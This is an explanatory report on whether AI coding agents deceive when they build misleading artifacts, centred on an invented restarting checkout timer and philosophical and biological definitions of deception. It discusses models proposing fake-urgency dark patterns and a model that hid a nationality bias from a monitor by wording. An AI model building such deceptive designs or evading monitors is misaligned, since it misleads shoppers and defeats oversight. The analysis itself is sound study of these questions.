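# When an AI System Counts as Deceiving Through the Things It Builds

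## The question and the case used throughout

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can mislead people directly, as when a chatbot gives a user a false answer. It can also build something, such as a web page, a program or a data set, that misleads people the system never interacts with. The first way is more familiar, but Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *Deception at Scale* that deception can also arise in what AI models produce, including code.

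In this report, an artifact is something made that then affects people or animals on its own, such as a web page, a program, a file or a spider's decoy. Its maker may be an animal, a person or an AI system. The commissioner is the person or firm that asks an AI system to build the artifact, and the target is the person or animal that the artifact misleads or could mislead. The question is when such a case counts as deception by the AI system, when only the artifact is deceptive, and when somebody has made a mistake.

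Heather Roff, a researcher on security and AI, raised an early form of this question in IEEE Spectrum's *AI Deception*. If deception requires intention, and intention requires a theory of mind, meaning some understanding of oneself and of what others think and want, then an AI system without a theory of mind cannot deceive. Only a human using the system as a tool can intend to deceive. If deception does not require intention, Roff argued, existing systems can deceive in many ways, including by omission. For example, a badly specified tax assistant might leave income off a return to keep the bill down.

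Misleading someone through an artifact differs from telling them something false. A listener can question the person speaking, but a web page keeps working after the AI system that wrote it has stopped running, so a visitor who doubts the page may have nobody to ask. The system also doesn't know the people it might mislead. When it writes a shop's checkout page, it has no exchange with the shoppers and no information about who they will be. The person who commissioned the artifact may not know what it contains either. The shop's owner can look at the finished page and approve it, but a glance does not reveal how the page behaves on a second visit or what it leaves out.

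### How a language model comes to build a web page

The AI systems in question are large language models, programs that produce text, including code, one small piece at a time. Developers first train them on a very large body of human-written text, much of it from the internet. As Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024) explain in *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, the model learns patterns in language by predicting the next word. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to reduce the errors in these predictions.

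The code of web pages is text too, so a model can learn from it how shops build their pages, including their use of deceptive design. A deceptive design, also called a dark pattern, is an interface feature that steers users against their interests. In *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) examined about 11,000 popular shopping websites, all predating AI-built shops, and found dark patterns on roughly 11 percent. They regard that as a lower bound because they analysed only text and visited only some of each site's pages. Krauß and colleagues argue that a model trained on such material may reproduce it without being asked.

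A model that predicts text well is not yet good at doing what people ask, so developers train it further. They have the model attempt tasks and give each attempt a score, called a reward. The score may come from people who compare two answers, from a second model that imitates those people's judgments, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward is only a number, with no explanation of why one page scored better than another, and training strengthens whatever raised the score, whether or not the developers intended it.

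A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it act on a computer. While a chatbot replies with code for the user to copy into place, a coding agent opens a project's files, writes and changes code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again, until it finishes the task or stops to ask for help. *SusBench* (2025), a test of how agents that operate a computer cope with dark patterns, describes a wider shift from chatbots to agents that complete tasks on people's behalf. Many agents also write working notes that set out the problem and a plan before the next action. The person who commissioned the page may see only the page and read neither the notes nor the code.

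### A timer that restarts

In an invented case, an online shop has a coding agent build its checkout page. The page shows a discount next to a clock that counts down from ten minutes under the words "Offer ends in". The clock restarts whenever a shopper opens the page, and the discount never ends. The code differs very little from that of an honest timer. An honest timer sets a deadline once and stores it, while the shop's timer sets a new deadline, ten minutes away, each time the page loads.

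The case has five versions, with the same page in all of them:

- **(a)** The shop asked only for a checkout page. The agent added the timer.
- **(b)** The shop asked for a checkout page that would bring in more sales, without mentioning a timer. The agent added one.
- **(c)** The shop asked for a false timer, and the agent built it.
- **(d)** The shop asked for more sales, as in (b), and the agent's working notes contain a line to the effect that shoppers will wrongly believe the offer is ending.
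- **(e)** The restart is a programming bug. The shop wanted a real ten-minute offer and the agent set about building one, but the code fails to store the deadline.

A shopper cannot tell these apart. They differ in what the shop asked for, what happened inside the agent, and whether the code works as intended.

Clocks of this kind are fairly common in real shops. Mathur and colleagues used a program to revisit shopping sites every four hours for five days, then combined the screenshots of each countdown timer into a video to see what happened at zero. They called a timer deceptive if it reset with the same offer still valid, or if it ran out and the offer continued. Of the 393 timers they found, 157 met this definition, on 140 websites. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) reviewed the Black Friday advertising of 50 retailers in November 2025. Around half made claims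 that concerned the regulator, and some used countdown timers for sales that continued past the time shown. Vuly, which sells play equipment, was one retailer that later paid penalties. According to Rijo (2026), in *ACCC fines James Lane and Vuly $59,400 over sales that ran past*, Vuly's website counted down to the end of an "up to 30% off" sale in early November. When the timer ran out, the discount rose to "up to 45% off" and a new countdown began.

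There is also evidence that an AI system may propose such a timer when the shop has asked only for sales. Krauß and colleagues had 20 people use ChatGPT to build pages for a fictitious shoe shop. Half built a product page, and half built a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. Participants had to phrase their requests neutrally, naming a business goal but no particular design. Most first drafts, which resemble version (a), contained no deceptive design. After two rounds of requests such as "we need to get more people to buy our product", which resemble version (b), every page contained some. One reply from ChatGPT recommended adding "urgency with a countdown timer" to create a fear of missing out, and none of the replies warned of the effect on shoppers. The study used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but Chen and colleagues found that prompts stressing business interests made deceptive designs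 more frequent with later models too. The proposed timer need not be false, since a shop could tie it to a real deadline.

### Misleading, lying, deceiving and error

To mislead is to cause a false or less accurate belief, or its equivalent in a simpler animal, whether or not this is deception. The restarting clock misleads any shopper who believes it, in all five versions. Some designs called deceptive do not mislead in this sense. For example, some shops label the button for declining a discount "No thanks, I like paying full price". Mathur and colleagues classify this as pressure through shame and not as deceptive, since the shopper can see what the button does. A clock that counts down to a real deadline also hurries the shopper, but it shows the true time left.

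Lying is much narrower. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, with the intention that the other person believe it to be true. An unmarried person who wears a wedding ring makes no statement, and so does not lie. An advertisement can be a lie addressed to its readers, and the words "Offer ends in" do make a statement. But the checkout page contains a lie only if someone both makes that statement and believes it false. In version (c), the shop's owner is an obvious candidate. In version (a), the owner may have no idea that the clock restarts, and it is far from clear that the agent believes anything about it.

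Deceiving suits artifacts better than lying does because it needs neither a statement nor an addressee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives its traditional definition as intentionally causing a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The unmarried person with the ring can deceive, and so can someone who packs a bag as if for a holiday to catch a thief. A lie that nobody believes is still a lie, but deceiving has to succeed, so a shopper who sees through the clock has not been deceived.

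One refinement of the definition requires the deceiver to bring about the evidence on which the false belief rests. Andrew deceives Ben if he writes a book that purports to show that there are vampires in England and it convinces Ben, but not if he merely gets Ben to read such a book by someone else. A shop that orders a false timer from a coding agent falls somewhere between these two cases. It did not write the timer, but it did more than point shoppers toward one that already existed.

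Philosophers disagree about whether the definition of deception should require an intention to deceive. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, in a 1977 paper, allowed that people can deceive unintentionally. Requiring intention from the outset would decide much of the question about AI before anyone had looked at the evidence. But without intention or something in its place, the definition is only "causing someone to believe what is false", which covers far too much. It would include a white object that looks red in a certain light. It would also include a person who announces a talk on "Lewis", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, to a listener who thinks of C. S. Lewis, and a person who gives the wrong day for the talk by mistake.

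A definition of deception must therefore exclude cases where someone is misled by mistake or accident. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, call this the error condition and require any acceptable account to meet it. In one of their examples, low-ranking tufted capuchin monkeys sometimes give an alarm call when no predator is near, which distracts the dominant animals and lets the caller get at the food. A capuchin may also give the call because it mistook something for a predator. The other monkeys hear the same false alarm in both cases, but only the first caller deceives them. Artiga and Paternotte describe the condition as uncontroversial. That is true among the biologists and philosophers of biology they cite, but less so among philosophers in general, since Chisholm and Feehan, among others, hold that one can deceive by accident. The condition is still a useful test, because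 anyone who counts the bug in version (e) as deception by the agent needs to explain what a mere error would look like.

### Three questions about one page

The checkout page raises three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the page is deceptive, whether the AI deceives, and who is answerable for the result.

Whether the artifact is deceptive can depend only on the page and its effect on shoppers. Mathur and colleagues could apply their test for timers without knowing who had written the code or why. Whether the AI deceives depends on the agent, so showing that the page is deceptive does not settle it. A printing press can produce a fraudulent prospectus, but nobody accuses the press of fraud. A coding agent contributes far more to its product than a press does, and the main dispute is over how much of that difference matters.

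Answerability concerns who may have to answer for the harm, whether that is the shop, the company that developed the model, or the firm that sells the agent. It does not require a finding about anyone's state of mind. James Lane, the furniture retailer in the other case that Rijo reports, advertised "Sale ends today!" on 3 December 2025 but kept its discounts for another week, and the ACCC found that it had decided on the extension before the sale began. The regulator's allegation against Vuly, by contrast, rested on what the timers and discounts did, yet both firms paid. Krauß and colleagues drew similar distinctions by asking their participants who had created the design, who should bear responsibility if it did harm, and whether the result was moral.

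Most of the disagreement is over what it takes to deceive. There are four views. On the intentional view, deceiving requires an intention, or a close equivalent, to cause a false belief. Biologists needed a different definition, because many animals mislead others without being able to form such an intention. On the sender-benefit view, a signal deceives when it misinforms its receiver and this systematically benefits the sender. On the functional view, which Artiga and Paternotte defend, a behavior or trait deceives when it misleads and its function is to mislead. On the outcome view, a product is deceptive when it moves people away from the beliefs they would hold if well informed.

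## The view that deceiving requires an intention

Under the traditional definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to hold a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. James Mahon, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deception, and the philosopher Thomas Carson have refined the wording.

Carson's version of the first condition also covers causing someone to go on believing something. A shop can therefore use a restarting clock to deceive a shopper who already thought the sale was ending and would otherwise have found out the truth. Philosophers disagree about whether keeping someone ignorant is enough to deceive them. Chisholm and Feehan count hiding part of a newspaper so that someone never learns of an earthquake as deception. Mahon replies that ignorance is not error, since not knowing the capital of Estonia differs from believing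 that it is Riga. On Mahon's view, a shop that leaves a fee off a page deceives shoppers only if they come to believe that the total is lower than it is.

Carson also considers a weaker form of the third condition, on which the deceiver need only lack the false belief he causes in someone else. Suppose Michael has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, when it is dangerous. On the weaker form, Michael deceives her. Mahon is not persuaded that such cases require changing the definition. The weaker form would matter for AI systems, though, because it is easier to show that a coding agent lacks a belief than that it holds the opposite one.

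The best argument for the fourth condition, intention, is that it separates deceiving from mistakes. The third condition already excludes a speaker who gives the wrong day for a talk, because that speaker believes the day is right. It does not exclude a speaker who announces a talk on "Lewis" and is wrongly taken to mean C. S. Lewis, because that speaker never believed the talk was about him. Only the lack of an intention to mislead makes this second case an accident.

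A second argument is that blame seems to depend on intention. People resent someone who meant to mislead them in a way they do not resent someone who made a mistake, and fraud law also considers the defendant's state of mind. But intention might affect only how much we blame someone for deceiving, and not whether they deceived, just as a person who knocks over a vase has broken it whether or not they meant to. The argument from mistakes is harder to answer, though it succeeds only if nothing except intention can distinguish mistakes from deception.

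### Reading belief and intention from behavior

*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) turns the definition into tests that do not require a view of the agent's mind. It represents a situation as a diagram in which arrows show what influences what, with each agent's decisions and payoffs marked. An analyst can then change one element of the diagram and work out how the agents would act.

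In this framework, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had known the proposition was false. An agent intends to influence something if that influence was its reason for acting, meaning that it would have done something else if the effect had already been in place.

Their main example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. The signaller defends or retreats, and the target then decides whether to attack, which benefits the target only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding an attack, and 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. In one equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player would gain by changing only their own), the signaller always defends and the target attacks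 only if it sees a retreat.

A weak signaller who defends earns 2 points, while one who retreats and is attacked earns 1. Retreating would earn 3 if the target were certain not to attack. The weak signaller therefore defends to prevent the attack. The target acts as though the signaller were strong, and it would attack if it knew the signaller was weak, so it has a false belief. The signaller defends whether it is strong or weak, so its behavior doesn't indicate that it believes it is strong.

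On this view, deception has three conditions: the signaller intends to bring about the target's decision, the target believes something false, and the signaller does not believe it. A tennis umpire who misjudges a ball does not meet the last condition, because the umpire believes the call. If a submarine crew honestly reports the position of a minefield and noise distorts the message on the way, the crew does not meet the first condition, because it did not intend the result.

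The first condition concerns the target's decision, whereas the traditional definition concerns the target's belief. A later paper supplies a way to test for either. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, say that an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In terms of expected utility, the average payoff an agent can expect, the comparison is:

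*expected utility of what the agent did ≤ expected utility of the alternative, with the outcome held fixed*

For the weak signaller, with "no attack" held fixed, the comparison is 2 ≤ 3. A further requirement, that no smaller set of outcomes would satisfy the comparison, excludes side effects. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to collect the money, because he would not light the fire if the money were coming anyway. But he would still light it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car. Necessary steps toward a goal count as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, since it would skip that step if the beans were already there.

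### Applying the tests to version (d)

In version (d), the agent predicts in its notes that shoppers will mistakenly believe the discount ends when the clock reaches zero. A shopper believes this, in the behavioral sense, if they buy now but would have waited had they known the truth. A shopper who would have bought immediately anyway does not count as believing it, whatever they thought, because their behavior does not depend on it.

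The agent does not believe the proposition either. It built a clock that restarts, and if the offer had really ended, it would have built one that stopped at the deadline. The test of its intention is whether it would have left the timer out if the same shoppers had been certain to buy without one. If so, it added the timer to bring about purchases, and all three conditions of the 2023 definition hold.

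The tests so far don't depend on the note. The agent in version (b) wrote no such note, but it passes them if it also added the timer to increase sales. The note matters for the traditional definition, which requires an intention to cause the false belief itself. Even under that definition, the note shows only that the agent foresaw the belief, as Bob foresaw the loss of the car.

A further test can help show whether the false belief is a means to the sale or only a side effect. Suppose a banner elsewhere on the site had already convinced shoppers that the offer was ending. If the agent would then drop the timer, it had been using the timer to produce that belief, but if it would keep the timer, perhaps because a moving clock draws attention to the price, the belief was only a side effect. The agent would more likely drop it, since a countdown increases sales mainly by persuading people that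 time is short. If so, the false belief is a means to the sale, and the agent in (d) intends it.

Such a test is hard to carry out on a real model. Ward and colleagues tried the 2024 version on GPT-4, now an old model. When a user asked about chewing aspirin during a heart attack, GPT-4 urged them to call for help. When told that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended to get the user to seek help. But GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. By the same reasoning, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, but more plausibly the added sentence either revealed what the text was or gave more weight to avoiding harm. The timer test has the same weakness, because telling an agent that shoppers already hold a false belief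 may draw its attention to the timer's falseness, and it may drop the timer for that reason.

### Thermostats and generalized beliefs

The behavioral test is also so broad that it may ascribe intentions to any system that adapts when its surroundings change, as the 2024 paper acknowledges. In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, a 2026 work-in-progress draft, Thormann accepts that very simple systems have something like beliefs and desires, but requires more for deception.

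Thormann calls these states g-beliefs and g-desires, with "g" for generalized. Together they cause behavior that tends to bring about what the system g-desires if what it g-believes is true. They must also be able to vary separately, so that changing only one of them leads to different behavior. Finally, they must exist because they have this effect, whether a designer put them there or training favored them. A table has neither g-beliefs nor g-desires, since it cannot behave differently. A thermostat has both. If it measures 17 degrees and its target is 20, it turns on the heating, and a change in either number can change what it does.

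On this basis Thormann defines strategic deception. A system strategically deceives someone if:

- its behavior causes them to hold a false g-belief, or keeps them from a true one;
- the system itself g-believes the truth;
- it g-desires that they be wrong on the point, and g-believes that its behavior will have this effect;
- these two states together produce the behavior.

A thermostat cannot meet these conditions, because its states concern only temperatures. A faulty one that shows 20 degrees in a cold room misleads the people there without representing their beliefs or aiming to change them. A coding agent might meet the conditions, but it would need an internal state that represents the clock's effect on shoppers' beliefs and a state directed at that effect, and both would have to help produce the code. A sentence in its notes would not be enough. Thormann cites research in which the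 internal activity of language models reflected what characters in a story believed, but leaves it to future experiments to test whether models also represent the effects of their own output on other people's beliefs and act on this.

The proposal makes the intentional view easier to apply to machines, but it departs somewhat from the ordinary idea of intention. Thormann concedes that it is not an adequate definition for humans or for any AI system that has genuine beliefs and intentions. Thormann thinks it mainly improves on definitions based only on effects, under which some honest errors count as deception.

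### Intending to mislead people one never meets

The agent might still intend to deceive shoppers it never meets, since people often deceive strangers at a distance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a person can lie to a bank by entering false answers at a cash machine. Deceiving also needs no addressee. Two people who know that the FBI is tapping their phone can deceive the FBI by discussing a meeting that will never happen.

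The deceiver also doesn't need to know on which occasion the deception will succeed. Alyce puts a fake rabbit in Evelyn's garden, where a shy real rabbit also lives. When Evelyn calls to say she sees a rabbit, Alyce cannot tell which one it is. Philosophers who use this case to argue for loosening the traditional definition hold that if it is the fake, Alyce has still deceived her.

The maker of a page therefore has a general plan that whoever opens it will believe the discount ends when the clock runs out. The 2024 paper by Ward and colleagues allows for such plans, because an agent can intend different outcomes in different circumstances. In one example, a spy signals the position of a minefield so that submarines will sail into it. The spy intends them to go east if the mines are in the east and west if they are in the west. If the signal never arrives and a submarine heads toward the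 mines by chance, the spy did not intentionally cause that. Similarly, a page's maker can intend to mislead every visitor whom the clock would sway, without intending anything about those who would have bought anyway.

A general plan is enough, but it has to include some representation of a visitor and of what the visitor will come to believe. An agent that adds a timer only because pages of this type usually have one has no plan about visitors, so on the intentional view it has reproduced a deceptive design without deceiving anyone.

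### Do language models have beliefs and intentions?

All of this assumes that an AI system can have beliefs and intentions, or something close enough. Thormann identifies two main arguments that language models can. One is that ascribing beliefs and goals to them explains and predicts their behavior better than describing their internal calculations does. The other comes from experiments in which researchers feed a model true and false statements and train a simpler program to distinguish them using only the model's internal activity. If the program succeeds, the model may be representing truth. Critics reply that this activity might instead track something that correlates with truth in the training data, such as social acceptability, and that models are too unstable to have beliefs.

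*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that a wide range of philosophical accounts of belief and desire imply that language agents, systems that use a language model to plan and act, can have both, partly because sentences in plain English guide what they do. It makes an exception for accounts that tie belief to the way human minds work. By contrast, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them. It argues that even if a model's words refer to things in the world, this does not show that the model refers to them intentionally.

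A third position, set out in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023), is that a chatbot plays a character and produces whatever a character of that kind would plausibly say. In the game of twenty questions, a person thinks of an object and sticks to it, while a chatbot only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user has it generate the final reveal again, it may name a different object, because it never had one in mind. On this view a chatbot cannot literally deceive on purpose, though it can play a character who does.

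This reading is less convincing for a coding agent. Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about models that had not yet been trained to be assistants. They also note that a chatbot could commit to its chosen object by writing it in a hidden monologue, which is roughly what an agent does when it writes a plan in its notes. They concede that the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look "a little moot" once the role-play has real effects, for instance through email. A role-played plan that leads a shopper to overpay also has a real effect. Shanahan's later *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) adds that a longer lifetime and a lasting memory could further reduce that difference.

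The most detailed criticism of the evidence is *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. It examines claims that AI models engage in "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals their developers did not intend, and compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers took such moments as proof of language. Then Herbert Terrace, at first an enthusiast, systematically recorded his own chimpanzee, Nim. He found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realizing it, and that Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, consisted of repeated requests for an orange.

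Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in the work on scheming, including reliance on striking anecdotes and a lack of control conditions. They also object to language that credits models with intentions the experiments have not established. In one study of a model playing chess against a strong program, the definition of hacking the game included unexpected moves, which could simply have been bad ones. They compare a model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster reveals little about what the actor wants. They say an agent deceives only if it misleads another while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts, and that experiments have to show both. They regard a model's written reasoning as suggestive but not conclusive, since it may reflect only part of the process that produced the output. The same caution applies to the note in version (d).

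The paper divided AI safety researchers. Mayne, in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, considers the paper's core recommendations hard to dispute, but reports that some researchers privately thought it missed the point. One reply draws the opposite conclusion from the actor comparison. If a model is best understood as playing characters with beliefs and aims, then words such as "believes" and "intends" are the right ones for those characters. A shop that hires a coding agent gets the assistant character, whose aims determine what goes into the page. Another reply is that research on strategic deception needs such words. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that distinguishing strategic deception from simpler behavior requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals, but add that for current models the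 facts may not settle which claims are right.

These replies justify talking about an AI system's intentions more than they justify any particular finding about them. They make it reasonable to ask whether a coding agent intended shoppers to believe something false, but answering that still requires controlled comparisons, like the one with the banner.

### Verdicts on the five timers, and the cost

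In version (e), nobody deceives anyone, because the agent meant to build a working timer and would have fixed the bug had it known about it. In version (d), the agent deceives the shoppers who fall for the clock, provided that it has the relevant states and that the false belief was its means of raising sales. Version (b) may be the same case without the revealing note. It counts as deception under the 2023 definition if the agent added the timer to raise sales, but the traditional definition also requires evidence that the agent intended shoppers to hold the false belief. In version (a), the agent may only have copied a common pattern, and without evidence of a plan the view does not count it as a deceiver.

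Version (c) is more awkward for this view. The shop wanted a false timer, so it deceives its customers. The agent may have known what the timer would do, but if it would have built whatever the shop ordered, misleading shoppers was not its reason for acting. It resembles a programmer who builds the false timer because the boss said so. Many people would say this programmer takes part in the deception. To agree with them, a defender of the view must either hold that anyone who knowingly carries out a plan shares its aim, or count foreseen side effects as intended.

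The main problem with the view is that it excludes deception by animals that have no intention to deceive. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of other species and eat the males that respond. Biologists treat this as a standard case of deception, although nobody supposes that the firefly plans what the male will believe. Smith and colleagues distinguish several levels of deception, following earlier work on animals. A stick insect misleads predators through the shape of its body. An opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. The intentional view counts the poker player as deceiving but excludes the insect, the opossum and the firefly.

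A defender can answer that "deception" is only a figure of speech in the other cases, but similar cases arise in AI. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarize loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. Training rewarded the model for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any open mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavored groups in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this, but Smith and colleagues think it more likely that it acquired a habit of harsher wording. On the intentional view, such a habit would not be deception, even though training rewarded summaries that hid the bias from the monitor.

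## The view that a misleading signal deceives when it benefits its sender

Biologists needed a definition of deception that covers the *Photuris* firefly, which lures males of another genus, *Photinus*, to their deaths by imitating mating flashes. Such a definition cannot require intention, but it must still exclude error. Artiga and Paternotte explain that biologists use the animals' interests instead of intention. The sender of a deceptive signal benefits from the exchange, and on most versions of the definition the receiver loses.

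The sender's benefit can mark a misleading signal as deceptive because it explains why the signal keeps being sent. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, an essay on an online forum, gives a simplified example about fireflies. The first imitation of a mating flash may be an accident, but it gets the imitator a meal, which makes it more likely to survive and pass on the disposition. Later generations then imitate the flash too, although no firefly planned it.

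The benefit to the sender has to be systematic, because a single benefit can come from an honest error. A capuchin monkey that gives a false alarm by mistake, for example, may still get food as a result.

### Two definitions from biology

The biologists William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki proposed the definition that AI researchers later borrowed. Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, quotes it from their 2005 book. In slightly simpler words, deception occurs when:

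- a receiver registers something, Y, from a sender;
- the receiver responds in a way that benefits the sender and would be appropriate if Y meant X;
- X is not the case.

For the firefly, Y is the flash, X is the presence of a mate, and the response is to approach. For the checkout page, Y is the running clock, X is that the discount ends in ten minutes, and the response is to buy now. The receiver does not have to be harmed.

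Birch objects that almost any response to a signal would be appropriate if the signal had the right meaning. An animal that flees when it hears an alarm call would be acting sensibly if the call meant that a car full of poachers was coming, but the absence of poachers does not make the call deceptive. Whether it is deceptive depends on its actual content, which the definition gives no way to determine. This is less of a problem for the timer, because it is labelled "Offer ends in". Field biologists nonetheless use similar criteria. *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* (2023) requires that a deceptive signal belong to the sender's normal repertoire, that the sender give it out of context so that receivers are likely to misread it, and that the receivers' typical response benefit the sender.

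The philosopher Brian Skyrms tried to avoid the question of content by working with probabilities. In a 2010 book he measured the information that a signal *m* carries about a state of the world *q* as

*I(m,q) = log2 (P(q|m) / P(q))*

Here *P(q)* is the probability of the state before the signal, and *P(q|m)* is its probability given the signal. The unit is the bit, so a value of 1 means the signal doubles the state's probability, −1 means the signal halves it, and 0 means the signal leaves it unchanged. A signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of a state that is not actual.

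Much harmless communication is misinformation in this sense. Suppose a shop uses the same banner, "Last few days", for sales with one day left and sales with three. When one day is left, the banner raises the probability of one day, which is true, but also of three days, which is false. Skyrms therefore reserved the word "deception" for misinformation that meets three conditions: the sender sends it systematically, it benefits the sender, and it harms the receiver. He added in a footnote that the last condition matters little.

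Artiga and Paternotte restate the two conditions as a comparison: the sender must do better, and the receiver worse, than if the receiver had made the best response to the actual state. A *Photinus* male that knew a *Photuris* female was flashing would stay away and live, and she would go hungry. A shopper who knew that the discount would continue could take time to compare prices, and the shop would lose some of those sales.

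### The measure applied to the timer

Suppose that offers are about to end on 20 percent of shop pages, and on 80 percent of the pages that show a timer. A timer then raises the probability that the offer is ending from 0.2 to 0.8, which is log2(0.8/0.2), or 2 bits. The probability that the offer will continue falls from 0.8 to 0.2, which is minus 2 bits. The offer on the page with the restarting clock continues, so the timer there carries 2 bits in favor of the false state and 2 bits against the true one.

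These figures depend on how honest timers are in general:

| Share of timers that are truthful | Bits toward "the offer is ending" | Bits toward "the offer will continue" |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | −2 |
| 60% | 1.6 | −1 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −1 | 0.2 |

The 60 percent row is close to what Mathur and colleagues found, if every timer that passed their test was truthful.

In the 20 percent row, offers are ending on pages with timers exactly as often as on pages in general. A timer therefore carries no information or misinformation, so by Skyrms's definition it cannot deceive. Yet a shopper who trusts timers will still hurry to buy, and will be wrong four times out of five. The measure captures how much evidence a timer provides, which can be very different from how much shoppers think it provides. If only 10 percent of timers are truthful, a false timer slightly raises the probability of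 the truth, which is that the offer is not ending. A shop could then defend its false timer on the grounds that nearly all other timers are false too.

*Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* works through a related problem using its firefly example. A male enters an area that contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing of interest with probability 1/2. At first only mates flash, so a flash makes him certain of a mate. Then predators begin to flash too. Once the males have adjusted, they can infer from a flash only that the area is not empty, and the probabilities become 2/3 for a mate and 1/3 for a predator. If a predator is there, the flash has doubled the probability the male assigns to the truth, from 1/6 to 1/3.

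The philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis, who define deceptive signals as ones that make the receiver's probabilities less accurate, accept that the predator's flash is not deceptive in this case. Birch counts this against them, since biologists regard such fireflies as a core example of deception. Skyrms's definition does better here, because the flash also doubles the probability of a mate when there is none. A reader's comment under the essay shows why it matters that a signal raises the probability of something false. Someone is looking for an object that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west. Two thirds of the people who know where it is give honest directions, and the rest point the opposite way. If the object is in the north and a dishonest witness says "south", the probability of north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, but the probability of south rises to 2/3, so the seeker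 walks south.

This does not help with the timer, because there are only two states and neither probability changes in the 20 percent row. A proposal by Skyrms and the philosopher Jeffrey Barrett, which the essay also describes, looks more promising. They derive a signal's meaning from the situations in which sender and receiver have a common interest. A shop with a real deadline and a shopper who wants the discount both benefit if the shopper understands the timer. The timer therefore means that the offer is ending, no matter how many other shops misuse it.

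### Birch's account: exploiting a useful habit

Birch also looks at how the receiver came to respond as it does. On his account, a signal sent in a state X is deceptive if it meets four conditions. In the timer example, X is the actual state, in which the discount continues.

- The signal elicits some behavior. The clock gets shoppers to buy at once.
- It does so because the behavior is useful in a different state, and the signal raises the probability of that state. Buying at once is useful when a discount is ending.
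- The sender sends it as part of a strategy, meaning a repeatable pattern of behavior that others can inherit or learn.
- Selection has maintained the strategy at least partly because of the payoffs from the receivers' behavior in X.

On this view, a deceptive sender exploits a tendency that benefits the receiver in other situations. *Photinus* males approach flashes because doing so has led to mating, and the predator exploits this tendency. The "Last few days" banner is not deceptive by this standard, because shoppers do well to act on it whether one day is left or three.

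Birch's probabilities "from the receiver's standpoint" are objective probabilities given the signals received, not the receiver's beliefs, since many animals may have no degrees of belief. His second condition therefore fails in the 20 percent row too, at least on current frequencies, because the clock no longer raises the probability of a real deadline. The other half of that condition offers a way to avoid this result. Shoppers hurry because hurrying paid off when they learned what timers meant, presumably when more timers marked real deadlines. If the probabilities come from that period, the false clock exploits a habit that those earlier timers created. This extends Birch's account to a case he does not discuss, but it fits his emphasis on the receiver's history.

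### How AI researchers adopted the approach

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, applied Searcy and Nowicki's definition to language models because it does not require anyone to ascribe intentions to an AI system. That reason still applies to today's far stronger models. The paper extended the definition so that withholding a signal can also count as deception. Searcy and Nowicki had left this out because biologists had mostly applied the idea to cooperating animals, whereas much animal signalling takes place between rivals. People want AI systems to cooperate with them, so on this version a checkout page that leaves out a fee can deceive, provided that the shoppers' response benefits the sender.

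Their account also uses benefit to separate deception from error, so an untrue output that does not benefit the system is an error. Kenton and colleagues thought this test would be easier to apply to AI than to animals, because evolutionary fitness is hard to measure, whereas developers choose a system's training objective and can measure how well the system meets it. They also thought the distinction was useful in practice, because developers may never eliminate all errors, which have many causes, but can change what benefits the system. The account does not require harm to the receiver, so a white lie counts as deception if it benefits the AI system that tells it.

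The survey *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (2025), led by Boyuan Chen and Jiaming Ji, gives a more formal version. A signaler sends a signal, and the receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if the action brings the signaler an "actual or potential" gain in utility, if the action is rational given the belief, and if the belief differs from the signaler's own. The survey calls it sustained deception when a series of signals keeps the receiver's beliefs away from the truth to the signaler's benefit.

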